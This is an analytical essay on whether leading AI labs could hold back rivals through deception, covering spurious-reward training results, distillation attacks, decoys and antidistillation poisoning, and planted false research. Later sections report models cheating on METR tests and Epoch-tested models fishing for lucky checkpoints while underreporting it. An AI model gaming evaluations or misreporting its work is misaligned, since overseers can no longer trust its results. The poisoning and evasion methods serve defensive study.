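| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
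| Chance | 21.4 |
| The required format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. The same method usually failed on Meta's Llama models and on OLMo2, an openly documented American model, and sometimes made these models worse.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, a limit in the training method that stops a single round from changing a token's probability too far. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 5% can rise to 6% or fall to 4%. A token with a probability of 90% can fall to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible, so clipping restrains only the pushes that make this token less likely. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so over many rounds the model does more of whatever it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math tended to reason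 by writing computer code, which happened to suit these problems.

A competing explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and got the same pattern on Qwen and Llama. It also found, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On problems that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards brought steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that the training leads the model to retrieve stored answers. None of this implies cheating by Alibaba, since the problems had been on the public web for years.

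Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen2.5-Math is very sensitive to how a question is presented. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the original group found a meaningless prompt that improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on this kind of training understated how well their models did before training. They say a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a good prompt.

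Each explanation fits poorly with some of the evidence. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that meaningless rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code. The paper suggests that such rewards work when a model is already well suited to the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training experiments on versions of an OLMo-2 model saved at different points in its development. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards, while some from the middle of training reached high accuracy with random ones. The effect is therefore not limited to Qwen or to writing code. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found the clipping effect too small to explain the gains, and describes the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and settings.

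The consequences for other papers are clearer than the cause. Nathan Lambert, one of the co-authors, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that most papers investigating this kind of training had used Qwen 2.5 models. Suppose a reader gives a new reward method a 10% chance of being useful. On Qwen2.5-Math, a useful method raises the score 80% of the time and a useless one 70% of the time. A reported gain then lifts the reader's belief only to

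(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 11%.

On a model where useless methods appear to succeed only 10% of the time, the same report would raise the probability that the method works to 47%. A paper that tests only Qwen models may still be right, but its main result is only weak evidence about whether the method works.

Researchers can strengthen such a paper with a control run that uses random rewards, much as cold fusion experimenters needed control cells of ordinary water. If the new method gains 25 points and random rewards gain 21, the method has added only four. Researchers can also test models from other families and use problems written after the model's release. The random-reward gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5-Math came out.

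The study casts doubt on smaller claims about which rewards work best and how little data they need, but it does not show that training on correct answers is useless. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the R1 model solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, which was held after the model was trained.

No one can reliably estimate the lost time, because nobody has counted the papers that used only Qwen, sorted their false conclusions from the true ones, or recorded how many laboratories built on those false conclusions. A laboratory that adopted a false result just after DeepSeek's report would have waited about five months for the public warning, but it could have found the problem much sooner by running its own control.

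### Proofs that a computer can check

Followers have a much better test for mathematical results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

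The withdrawn papers made up 0.4% of the release. A mathematician who had begun to build on one of them lost a day at most. Mistakes may remain in other manuscripts, but a computer can catch errors of this kind if somebody writes the proof as code.

Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked. A sign error that broke the argument would make the check fail. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians would otherwise have to trust one another's work, because nobody can personally verify every result. With Lean, a follower can accept a proof without trusting the leader's honesty or competence.

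Translating proofs into Lean used to take too long to be practical. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) roughly estimates how long people would have needed to translate a 166-page proof that OpenAI had published. It assumes 40 hours per page for a textbook and 20 times as much for research, which comes to 132,800 hours, while OpenAI took 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but without it the job would still have taken one person more than three years of full-time work.

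A person must still confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians care about. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that a mistake in translation can produce a true theorem about the wrong thing, without any error message. But reading a statement takes much less work than checking a long proof.

AI laboratories cannot check their training methods with Lean, which checks only mathematics. To find the best exponent for model size or the value of a reward, a follower has to pay to train models and compare the results. A rival could use Lean to confirm OpenAI's theorems, but not to learn how to train a model that could prove them.

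## False material planted for those who copy AI models

A company can copy some of a stronger AI model's abilities without knowing how that model was trained. In distillation, it trains its own model (the student) on the stronger model's answers (the teacher's). This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. Because the student is trained on whatever the teacher returns, the company running the teacher can put false or unhelpful material into a rival's training data.

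### The scale of the copying

Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over rivals who distil those models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

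Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger figures and names more companies. Most of the numbers below are minimums.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | – | 151 million from May to July |
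| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and they rest on network addresses, payment patterns and account data that outsiders cannot examine. DeepSeek faced a similar accusation in early 2025, after it released R1. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that rebuttals followed and that the allegations resurfaced in 2026. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including all three from Anthropic's February report, of large-scale copying, according to MeriTalk. The agencies may have relied partly on what American AI companies told them.

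Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower that moves this quickly probably starts collecting answers before checking them for tampering.

### The "fake tools" option

On March 30, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak exposed the software around the model but not the model itself. Anthropic soon withdrew the package, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already copied it more than 40,000 times.

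Alex Kim, a daily user of Claude Code, read the files and described them the next day on his blog, alex000kim (2026). He found an option labelled "fake tools", which appears to be a *decoy*, meaning false material that a leader plants for copyists to collect along with the real thing.

A programming assistant works by calling tools, such as one that reads a file or one that runs a command, and its model receives a written definition of each tool it may use. When the option is on, Claude Code adds a line to its requests asking Anthropic's server to mix definitions of nonexistent tools in with the real ones. If a rival recorded the exchanges and trained its own model on them, that model might learn to call tools that its users do not have.

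The leaked code doesn't show how much of this ever happened. LocoreMind's *Security Deep Dive* points out that Anthropic's server generates the false definitions, so the files contain only the request for them. Claude Code sends that request only if the build includes the feature, the user is working from the command line, the request goes through Anthropic's own service, and Anthropic has turned on a remote switch, which is off by default.

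The code is evidence only that Anthropic had built the user's side of a decoy system and could turn it on remotely, but later writers have often treated the decoy as an established fact. The security company Trend Micro describes it as a mechanism that injects fake tool definitions. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) cites Kim's post as evidence that Anthropic had deployed it.

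An Anthropic spokesperson called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach," but did not address the fake-tools option. The company had announced in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful to people copying the model, and fake tools would fit that description. Its September report lists several defences, including identity checks and summaries that replace Claude's full reasoning, but no decoys. Anthropic may have abandoned the idea, never switched it on, or preferred not to mention a trick that depends on secrecy.

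Kim estimated that a serious copyist could get around even a working version after about an hour with the source code, because the user's own program has to request the decoys. A copyist who accessed Claude another way would never receive them. A copyist with a large collection of transcripts might also spot the false tools. If Claude never calls a certain tool in a million recorded sessions, the copyist can delete its definition without losing anything. Kim thought the leak hurt Anthropic mainly by revealing its plans, since the company could rewrite the code but could not make the plans secret again.

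### Answers that teach badly

Fake tools corrupt the material around an answer. Researchers have also tried altering the answer itself so that it remains useful to a reader but trains a student model poorly. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method.

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random. Antidistillation sampling changes these probabilities. Since the leader does not know what model its rival will train, it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It makes a second version of the stand-in and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that increases errors on a set of test problems. If the worse version favours a token more than the original does, learning that token should push a student in the wrong direction. The leader therefore makes the token more likely:

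new probability ∝ teacher's probability × e^(λΔ).

Here Δ measures how much more the worse version favours the token, and λ sets the strength of the alteration. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second token's weight rises to 0.4 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.66, and its probability after rescaling is 52%. One such change has little effect, but an answer may contain hundreds of tokens.

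Savani and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and a student of 3 billion from a different family. The teacher still solved 70% of the problems, but training on its answers left the student worse than before. When the researchers instead made the teacher's choices more random, they did the same damage to the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

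However, the altered text can look very odd. In one sample, from a setting where the teacher solved 82% of the problems, the teacher correctly worked out how much a girl called Betty still had to save, then twice called her "Stingy Betty", the second time after the stray word "beverage". Another sample, from a setting where the teacher solved about 71%, began with the word "fiber" repeated over and over. Paying customers would complain about such answers, and someone copying the model would become suspicious after reading a few.

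Two newer methods try to avoid this. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model, so that the teacher avoids tokens only a strong model would choose. The reasoning stays more readable, and the teacher takes 1.6 times as long as usual to write an answer, compared with 2.9 times for antidistillation sampling.

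In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) alter the style of a teacher model's reasoning by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. The teacher might use dense jargon, wander into an irrelevant problem, or make a false start and then correct it. Only users that a detector has flagged as copyists get the altered answers, an arrangement the paper calls a "covert trap". Copyists open new accounts when they are banned, but when deceived they keep paying for bad data and discover the problem only after training on it.

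| Method | Cost to honest users | Loss to an unsuspecting copy | Loss after a countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | 5 points of accuracy | 23 points | 5 points |
| Blending with a weaker model | 6 points | 18 points | 7 points |
| Altered style | None, unless wrongly flagged | Roughly 6–12% | Little or none |

The first two rows come from Allouah and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, and the third from Ngo and Chattopadhyay's tests on GSM8K and a harder set of mathematics problems. The style changes had much less effect on multiple-choice questions.

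### What copyists can do about it

In the countermeasure in the first two rows, the copyist estimates during training which answers are improving its student on a separate set of problems and gives those answers more weight. This requires no new questions to the teacher. It cut the student's loss from antidistillation sampling to about 5 points, roughly what honest users lost. A leader using antidistillation sampling at that setting would handicap its customers about as much as its rival and take nearly three times as long to produce each answer.

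Libon and colleagues tested even simpler responses to the same method. Deleting repeated passages recovered much of the student's accuracy. A copyist that also sent twice as many requests, asking again when an answer was wrong, recovered nearly all of it at the milder settings. A leader cannot easily forbid repeat requests, because honest customers also ask again after a wrong answer.

Most earlier tests stopped once the student had finished copying. Javaheri and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek and other developers do when they build reasoning models. They altered a teacher's answers at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After the extra training, students that had copied from the two weaker alterations were almost as good as one that had learned from unaltered answers, and better than one that had not copied at all. Only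 the strongest alteration did lasting damage, and a teacher that inaccurate would have no customers. The researchers thought that even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

Their experiments used small models and only mathematics, so the results may not apply to a large model learning to write software. But a large laboratory would have more money for further training than these researchers did, so a mild alteration seems unlikely to hurt it more.

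The style changes failed when Ngo and Chattopadhyay had a capable model rewrite the altered answers in plain language, and student models learned easily from the results. Some of the most disruptive styles made especially good training material after rewriting, because the long answers contained more detail. Copyists may already be doing something similar for other reasons. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used Claude to clean up captured reasoning, processing about 770,000 exchanges in ten days. Such cleanup could remove much of the damage even if Zhipu never suspected any.

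Rewriting costs money, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay defend their method as a cheap way to raise a copyist's costs. Javaheri and colleagues think this kind of processing costs little compared with the reinforcement learning that follows. Rewriting could be expensive at the scale Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, but it requires no new research.

### How much of the data must be false

A copyist can also dilute the false material with answers from elsewhere. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's tests, the student model's performance clearly fell only when at least 75% of its training answers had been altered. At 50% or less, it performed about as well as it did with unaltered answers. Suppose a copyist gets 60% of its answers from one leader, whose detector catches 80% of the requests. Then 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the training data is altered, which would have had almost no effect in these tests.

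To slow a rival down, a leader has to damage the general skill of the rival's model, and a few hundred bad examples among millions of good ones are unlikely to do that. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its prompt, and that larger models needed no more documents than small ones. That attack trains the model to give one narrow response to a rare phrase and leaves its other abilities alone, so it doesn't show that a few hundred documents could slow a rival down.

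Altering more answers would put more honest users at risk. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests come from copyists, and a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 1% of the honest requests. That 1% is 99 requests, so more than half of the altered answers would go to honest users. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not measure this risk. They assumed the leader already had a working detector.

Some copying is almost impossible to target with false answers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts that resellers had recorded from other people's use of Claude. Those users may have had no connection with any laboratory, so a detector looking for copyists would be unlikely to flag them, and SenseTime would receive unaltered answers. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude, and that Moonshot showed those customers Claude's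 replies. False answers sent to Moonshot would therefore have reached people who had copied nothing and thought they were using a Chinese model.

### Altered answers compared with altered chips

The altered products in the Farewell operation depended on a channel the Soviet Union trusted, a flaw that inspection would miss, and a delayed failure. AI decoys use a similar channel. A copyist that worked to obtain a leading company's answers has reason to think them genuine, as a KGB officer did with a chip he had arranged to steal. But the CIA could prepare a product for a single buyer, whereas an AI company serves customers and copyists through the same system and has to guess which is which.

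The altered chips were supposed to pass Soviet quality tests. The most obvious test of a model's answer is whether its final result is correct, and a copyist who checks only that will keep an altered answer that passes. The style changes also hold up fairly well when someone reads the text, since false starts and digressions occur in ordinary reasoning. Antidistillation sampling often produces text that readers can see is flawed.

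The greatest difference is how long the failure takes to appear. Soviet engineers could have built a bad chip into many machines before it stopped working. A copyist tests its student model as soon as training ends. Before that, it can train a small model on a sample of the answers to see whether it improves. Some copyists evidently run trials first. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, then built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked. The effect of fake tools might take longer to appear, since a student could do well on standard tests and call a nonexistent tool only in an unusual session. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether that has happened.

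Repairs are also easier for a copyist than for a factory, which has to find and replace each bad chip. The copyist can delete the suspect answers and train again from an earlier version of its model. It loses the money and time spent on one training run, and any product it had already released with the flaw.

Copyists could also learn from Anthropic's public announcement in February, and later from the leaked code, that the material they collect may be spoiled. Weiss expected exposure to make the Soviets distrust everything they had stolen, but a copyist can instead test each batch of answers and keep whatever improves its model.

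A company copying an AI model can also go to another supplier. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Fable model but gave up because the model's safeguards got in the way. Anthropic had protected those skills without deceiving Zhipu, but Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

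## Could an AI leader hold back its rivals by deceiving them?

Altered answers from a model can harm only a company that trains on them. A leader that wanted to hold back more of its rivals would try to mislead them about the research itself, such as which training methods work or what its unreleased models can do. It could do this in papers, public announcements, or internal documents that it expected spies to steal.

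### Why it might work

Errors in advice about large training runs are hard to detect because few laboratories would pay for a second run just to test a rival's advice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and later models have used much more computing power. Small experiments are an imperfect substitute because results can change with size. OpenAI's rule for model size, for example, came from small models and was wrong for large ones. A leader that knew of a method that helps small models but harms large ones could mislead its rivals by publishing accurate small-model results and omitting the harm to large models.

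Secrecy also makes followers easier to mislead. One false paper does little harm to a follower that has nine other independent papers on the same question, but a follower with a single hint has nothing to check it against. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes what outsiders know about the automation of AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies." But a company that publishes little also has fewer chances to publish something false, and followers can go wrong without being deceived. After o1, several groups took doubtful routes simply because OpenAI had said so little about how the model worked.

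AI could write false research in bulk, which is the newest part of the argument. Suppose a leader can generate a convincing false paper for $100, and a follower needs 3,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to test its method. At $2 an hour, each test costs $6,000. A thousand false papers would then cost the leader $100,000 to generate and the follower $6 million to test.

Some published proposals resemble parts of the Farewell operation. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's plan to give suspected copyists bad training material is a small commercial version of it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to use the threat of sabotage to deter each other from seeking AI dominance, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs. A spoiled run could mislead engineers much as an altered chip would, since they might blame their own design. Feeding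 a rival false research would be closer to the misleading stealth data that Weiss says the Pentagon supplied, but neither plan depends on it.

### Why it would probably fail

No single company is far enough ahead to be its rivals' only guide. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months. At the same rate, Google's 3-point gap would be about six weeks. A follower can therefore compare three leaders, and a false method from one of them would fit badly with what the other two published or sold. If the lie did hold back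 one rival, the third company would benefit without sharing the risk.

People also move between these companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and in 2025 Meta hired Shengjia Zhao from OpenAI and made him chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. Researchers who change jobs may not take trade secrets with them, but they can still reveal a lot by looking doubtful when new colleagues propose a certain method. A leader could hide the truth from its own staff too, but then they would also waste time on the false method. Casey could limit knowledge of the Farewell operation to a few people because the CIA did not have to run factories on the same plans.

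The false lead might also turn out to work, a risk that the nerve-agent deception shared. A method that the leader invents and never tests at full scale might succeed, and an approach that failed in the leader's own experiments might work with another laboratory's data and settings.

Lies about what a model can do are especially short-lived, because anyone can buy access and test it. Outside testing before release is not fully independent. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what the group published. METR (2026) still reported that it had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, for example by extracting a hidden answer. The model's score depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. None of this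 testing would show how OpenAI had trained the model, so a lie about training methods could last much longer than one about ability.

Many claims about methods are quick to test as well. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave people and AI models eight open-ended problems typical of leading AI research and allowed each attempt at most 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. At $2 an hour, an attempt costs at most $80, less than the $100 assumed above for writing a false paper. Flooding a follower with false research would therefore be worthwhile only for claims that need large tests. Most researchers also ignore papers by people they have never heard of, so the leader would probably have to put its own name on the false ones.

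Lying about its research would create legal trouble for an AI leader. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers would pay a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI, and a leading laboratory would be accountable to far more investors and customers. False documents left for a thief carry much less legal risk, since no investor or customer relies on them. But they would have to sit in the company's own files, where its staff and AI agents might use them by mistake, and a thief who copied the model itself would still have the genuine product.

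### How long a delay to expect

A false lead of moderate quality would delay a follower by days. Suppose the follower has a 50% chance of believing the lead, would then put 30% of its effort into it, and would find the error after two months. By the rule for lost time, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.3 months, or about nine days. The table shows the expected loss under other assumptions.

| False lead | Chance believed | Effort diverted | Time until found | Expected loss |
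|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research idea | 50% | 30% | 2 months | 9 days |
| Bad recipe for a large training run, found at the end | 50% | 60% | 3 months | 27 days |
| The same recipe, found after two weeks | 50% | 60% | Half a month | 4 to 5 days |
| Ordinary idea that causes a six-month loss | 50% | 30% | 40 months | 6 months |
| Idea that takes over the whole laboratory | 50% | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |

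The second and third rows differ only in when the follower notices the flaw. Engineers watch a model's error throughout training and can stop early, so the leader would need a flaw that stayed hidden until training ended, such as one that makes the model fail at long tasks but still score well on standard tests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best model with downloadable weights. On December 3, 2026, that best model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. A deception that added nine days would lengthen the gap by about a tenth, but nobody could detect it from these figures because the gap also changes for ordinary reasons. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model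 appeared. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon could read the same public research as Moonshot.

The gap in cybersecurity is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The nine days expected from the false lead would add only about 5% to that gap. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the underlying scores come from only a few tests. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. The three-month uncertainty in the July estimate is ten times the expected effect of the false lead.

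All these figures compare models the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap in research could be larger or smaller than the gap in products.

To delay a follower by six months on average, an ordinary false lead would have to go undetected for 40 months. One that began in August 2023, when GPT-4 was still the best public model, would only now have caused that delay. OpenAI's mistaken rule for model size, which many laboratories had reason to correct, lasted 26 months. If the leader counts only cases where the follower believes the lie, the false lead would need to go undetected for 20 months, which is still a long time in AI research.

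A leader could instead plant many shorter false leads, though the follower would probably trust each one less than the last. If it stayed equally trusting, twenty leads that each wasted nine days would delay it by six months. If each new lead were 20% less likely to be believed than the one before, the total expected delay could never exceed 9 ÷ 0.2 = 45 days, however many the leader planted.

A larger delay is most plausible where work is slow and hard to reverse. A follower that chose the wrong chip design or built a data centre for the wrong kind of training might need more than a year to recover. But such decisions usually involve many engineers and suppliers, who could find the mistake.

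A delay of a few days may also come to matter more. Sherburn estimates that the efficiency with which the best models use experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, efficiency rises about 7% in nine days. But the models' final scores on the same problems doubled only every 14.6 months, which is a gain of little more than 1% in nine days. A leader that expected the faster rate to continue, and thought that the first company to automate its research would pull away from the rest, might accept some risk to delay its rivals even briefly.

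### Whether AI can do the checking

If AI models could check research well, followers would find errors sooner. The models would need to be good at choosing which claims are worth testing and at running the tests.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured something close to the ability to choose. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. An AI model has to identify which proposal in each pair that researcher preferred.

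The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 77% by comparing the answers with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

Baig and colleagues found some of the reasons. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though the researchers could measure this on only 18 pairs.

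Asking the same model many times would probably not solve the problem, because copies of one model share the same biases and so tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of eleven judges who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 75% of the time, close to the human figure, if the judges were independent.

The human result of 77% is also less impressive than it looks, because it applies to pairs that one researcher had found easy to separate. Without a filter for confidence, and before any discussion, two researchers who had spent about six minutes on each proposal agreed on which was better only 53% of the time. A laboratory that skimmed a thousand AI-written papers at that speed would need about 100 hours and would learn little about which ones to test. However, TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal would have worked or whether its results were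 real. A model might be better at finding an impossible number than at predicting a researcher's taste.

AI models are better at designing experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. In Sherburn's test, the model decided what to try while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert (with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37 times), at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost. If the central estimate applied to checking a rival's claim, a two-month check would take 26 days, and the expected loss from the ordinary false lead would fall from nine days to four.

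Models do much worse when they have to carry out a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether they could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. It gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Neither had seen the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for Sol's slower method, and this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods.

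Both models also misreported their work. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and records of their reasoning show that they knew the improvement came from chance. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol did not mention them at all. So a laboratory that uses AI models as researchers may receive false results from them even if no rival is deceiving it. Owen and Bye found that people had to check every submission.

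The same test shows how AI could wrongly reject a true result. Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to use the method, got several negative results and gave up on it. A follower that asked such a model to check a rival's claim might conclude that the rival was lying when the model's experiment was at fault.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents are also slow to leave a dead end. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two trials in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the people who wrote the original papers rejected both results. One recurring problem was that the agents were bad at abandoning failed approaches. Two questions are too few to show how common this is, but a follower that had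 such an agent pursue a false lead could lose more time than the rule predicts.

For now, AI helps a follower most when people choose which claims to check, set up a clear test and look at the raw results. This approach still favours followers, because they can repeat a small experiment for very little money, but it protects them much less against a false claim about something that appears only in the largest models.

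### A claim without a method

Rivals can find themselves having to judge a claim they cannot test, as a recent announcement shows. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly stated that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

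A rival that believed the statement would still learn that AI models can find such weaknesses, which may be the most useful thing to know before starting a search. It would also learn roughly where to look. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the American government's new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Those standards mainly replace older methods for exchanging secret keys and signing messages, so a rival would probably start with the older methods.

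Two laboratories succeeded, which suggests that the search is not extraordinarily difficult for a model of this strength. The evidence would be better if the rival knew the dates, because the two discoveries were not fully independent if one company began looking only after hearing about the other's result.

The companies' own behaviour supports the claim. They brought forward their switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which takes money and engineers. That makes it less likely that the claim is a casual exaggeration, though somebody determined to mislead a foreign government might still commit the money and staff, particularly as the companies would have needed to switch eventually.

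Outside confirmation helps more, although in this case it was somewhat confusing. On December 2, three US agencies said that American companies had disclosed the discoveries and that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a separate notice. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They might differ only in emphasis, since a weakness can be serious for state secrets long before it matters to a shopper. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before officials and the companies coordinated their message.

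The companies had also consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, so the agencies were not fully independent. An American bank could reasonably rely on them anyway, but a Chinese laboratory would want evidence that did not depend on anyone's word.

Cryptography offers an unusually good way to provide it. A company that can break a certain kind of code can publish the solution to a public challenge, such as a secret key that nobody could otherwise have worked out, without revealing its method. Anyone can then check the answer in seconds. The joint statement contained no such demonstration, for good reason, since a demonstration would have told attackers which algorithm was weak. Most claims about AI training can't be proved this way, because a finished model shows that some method worked but not which one.

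The evidence is strong enough to treat the claim as true. A false claim would have been a poor way to slow a rival. It might have sent some of the rival's best mathematicians after weaknesses that did not exist, but it might also have prompted a search that found real ones, much as Richter's false announcement led Spitzer to the stellarator. Banks, software companies and governments would have rushed to make an expensive change unnecessarily early, although most would have had to make it later. Investors who had traded on the news could have sued. The next time either company found a real weakness, fewer people would have acted on the warning.

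Even a suspicious rival government has good reason to follow the advice, because keeping its old cryptography would leave its secrets exposed if the statement were true. If the statement were false, following the advice would mostly mean adopting better protection earlier than necessary.

### Safety claims that rivals rely on

A leader's false claim about safety could speed a follower up rather than delay it. If a leader says that a kind of model is safe to release, or that a safeguard works, a follower may skip its own tests. This could harm the follower's customers or people with no connection to either company.

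Misleading claims are more likely to come from mistakes than from deliberate deception. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, meaning that the model made things up in that share of cases. Fortune (2026) compared saved copies of the announcement and found that a version from about two hours later gave 2%. The figure for the previous model had also fallen, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made corrections so that users could compare the models properly. A rival using the first figures would have had the wrong target, though both versions showed a large difference between the two models.

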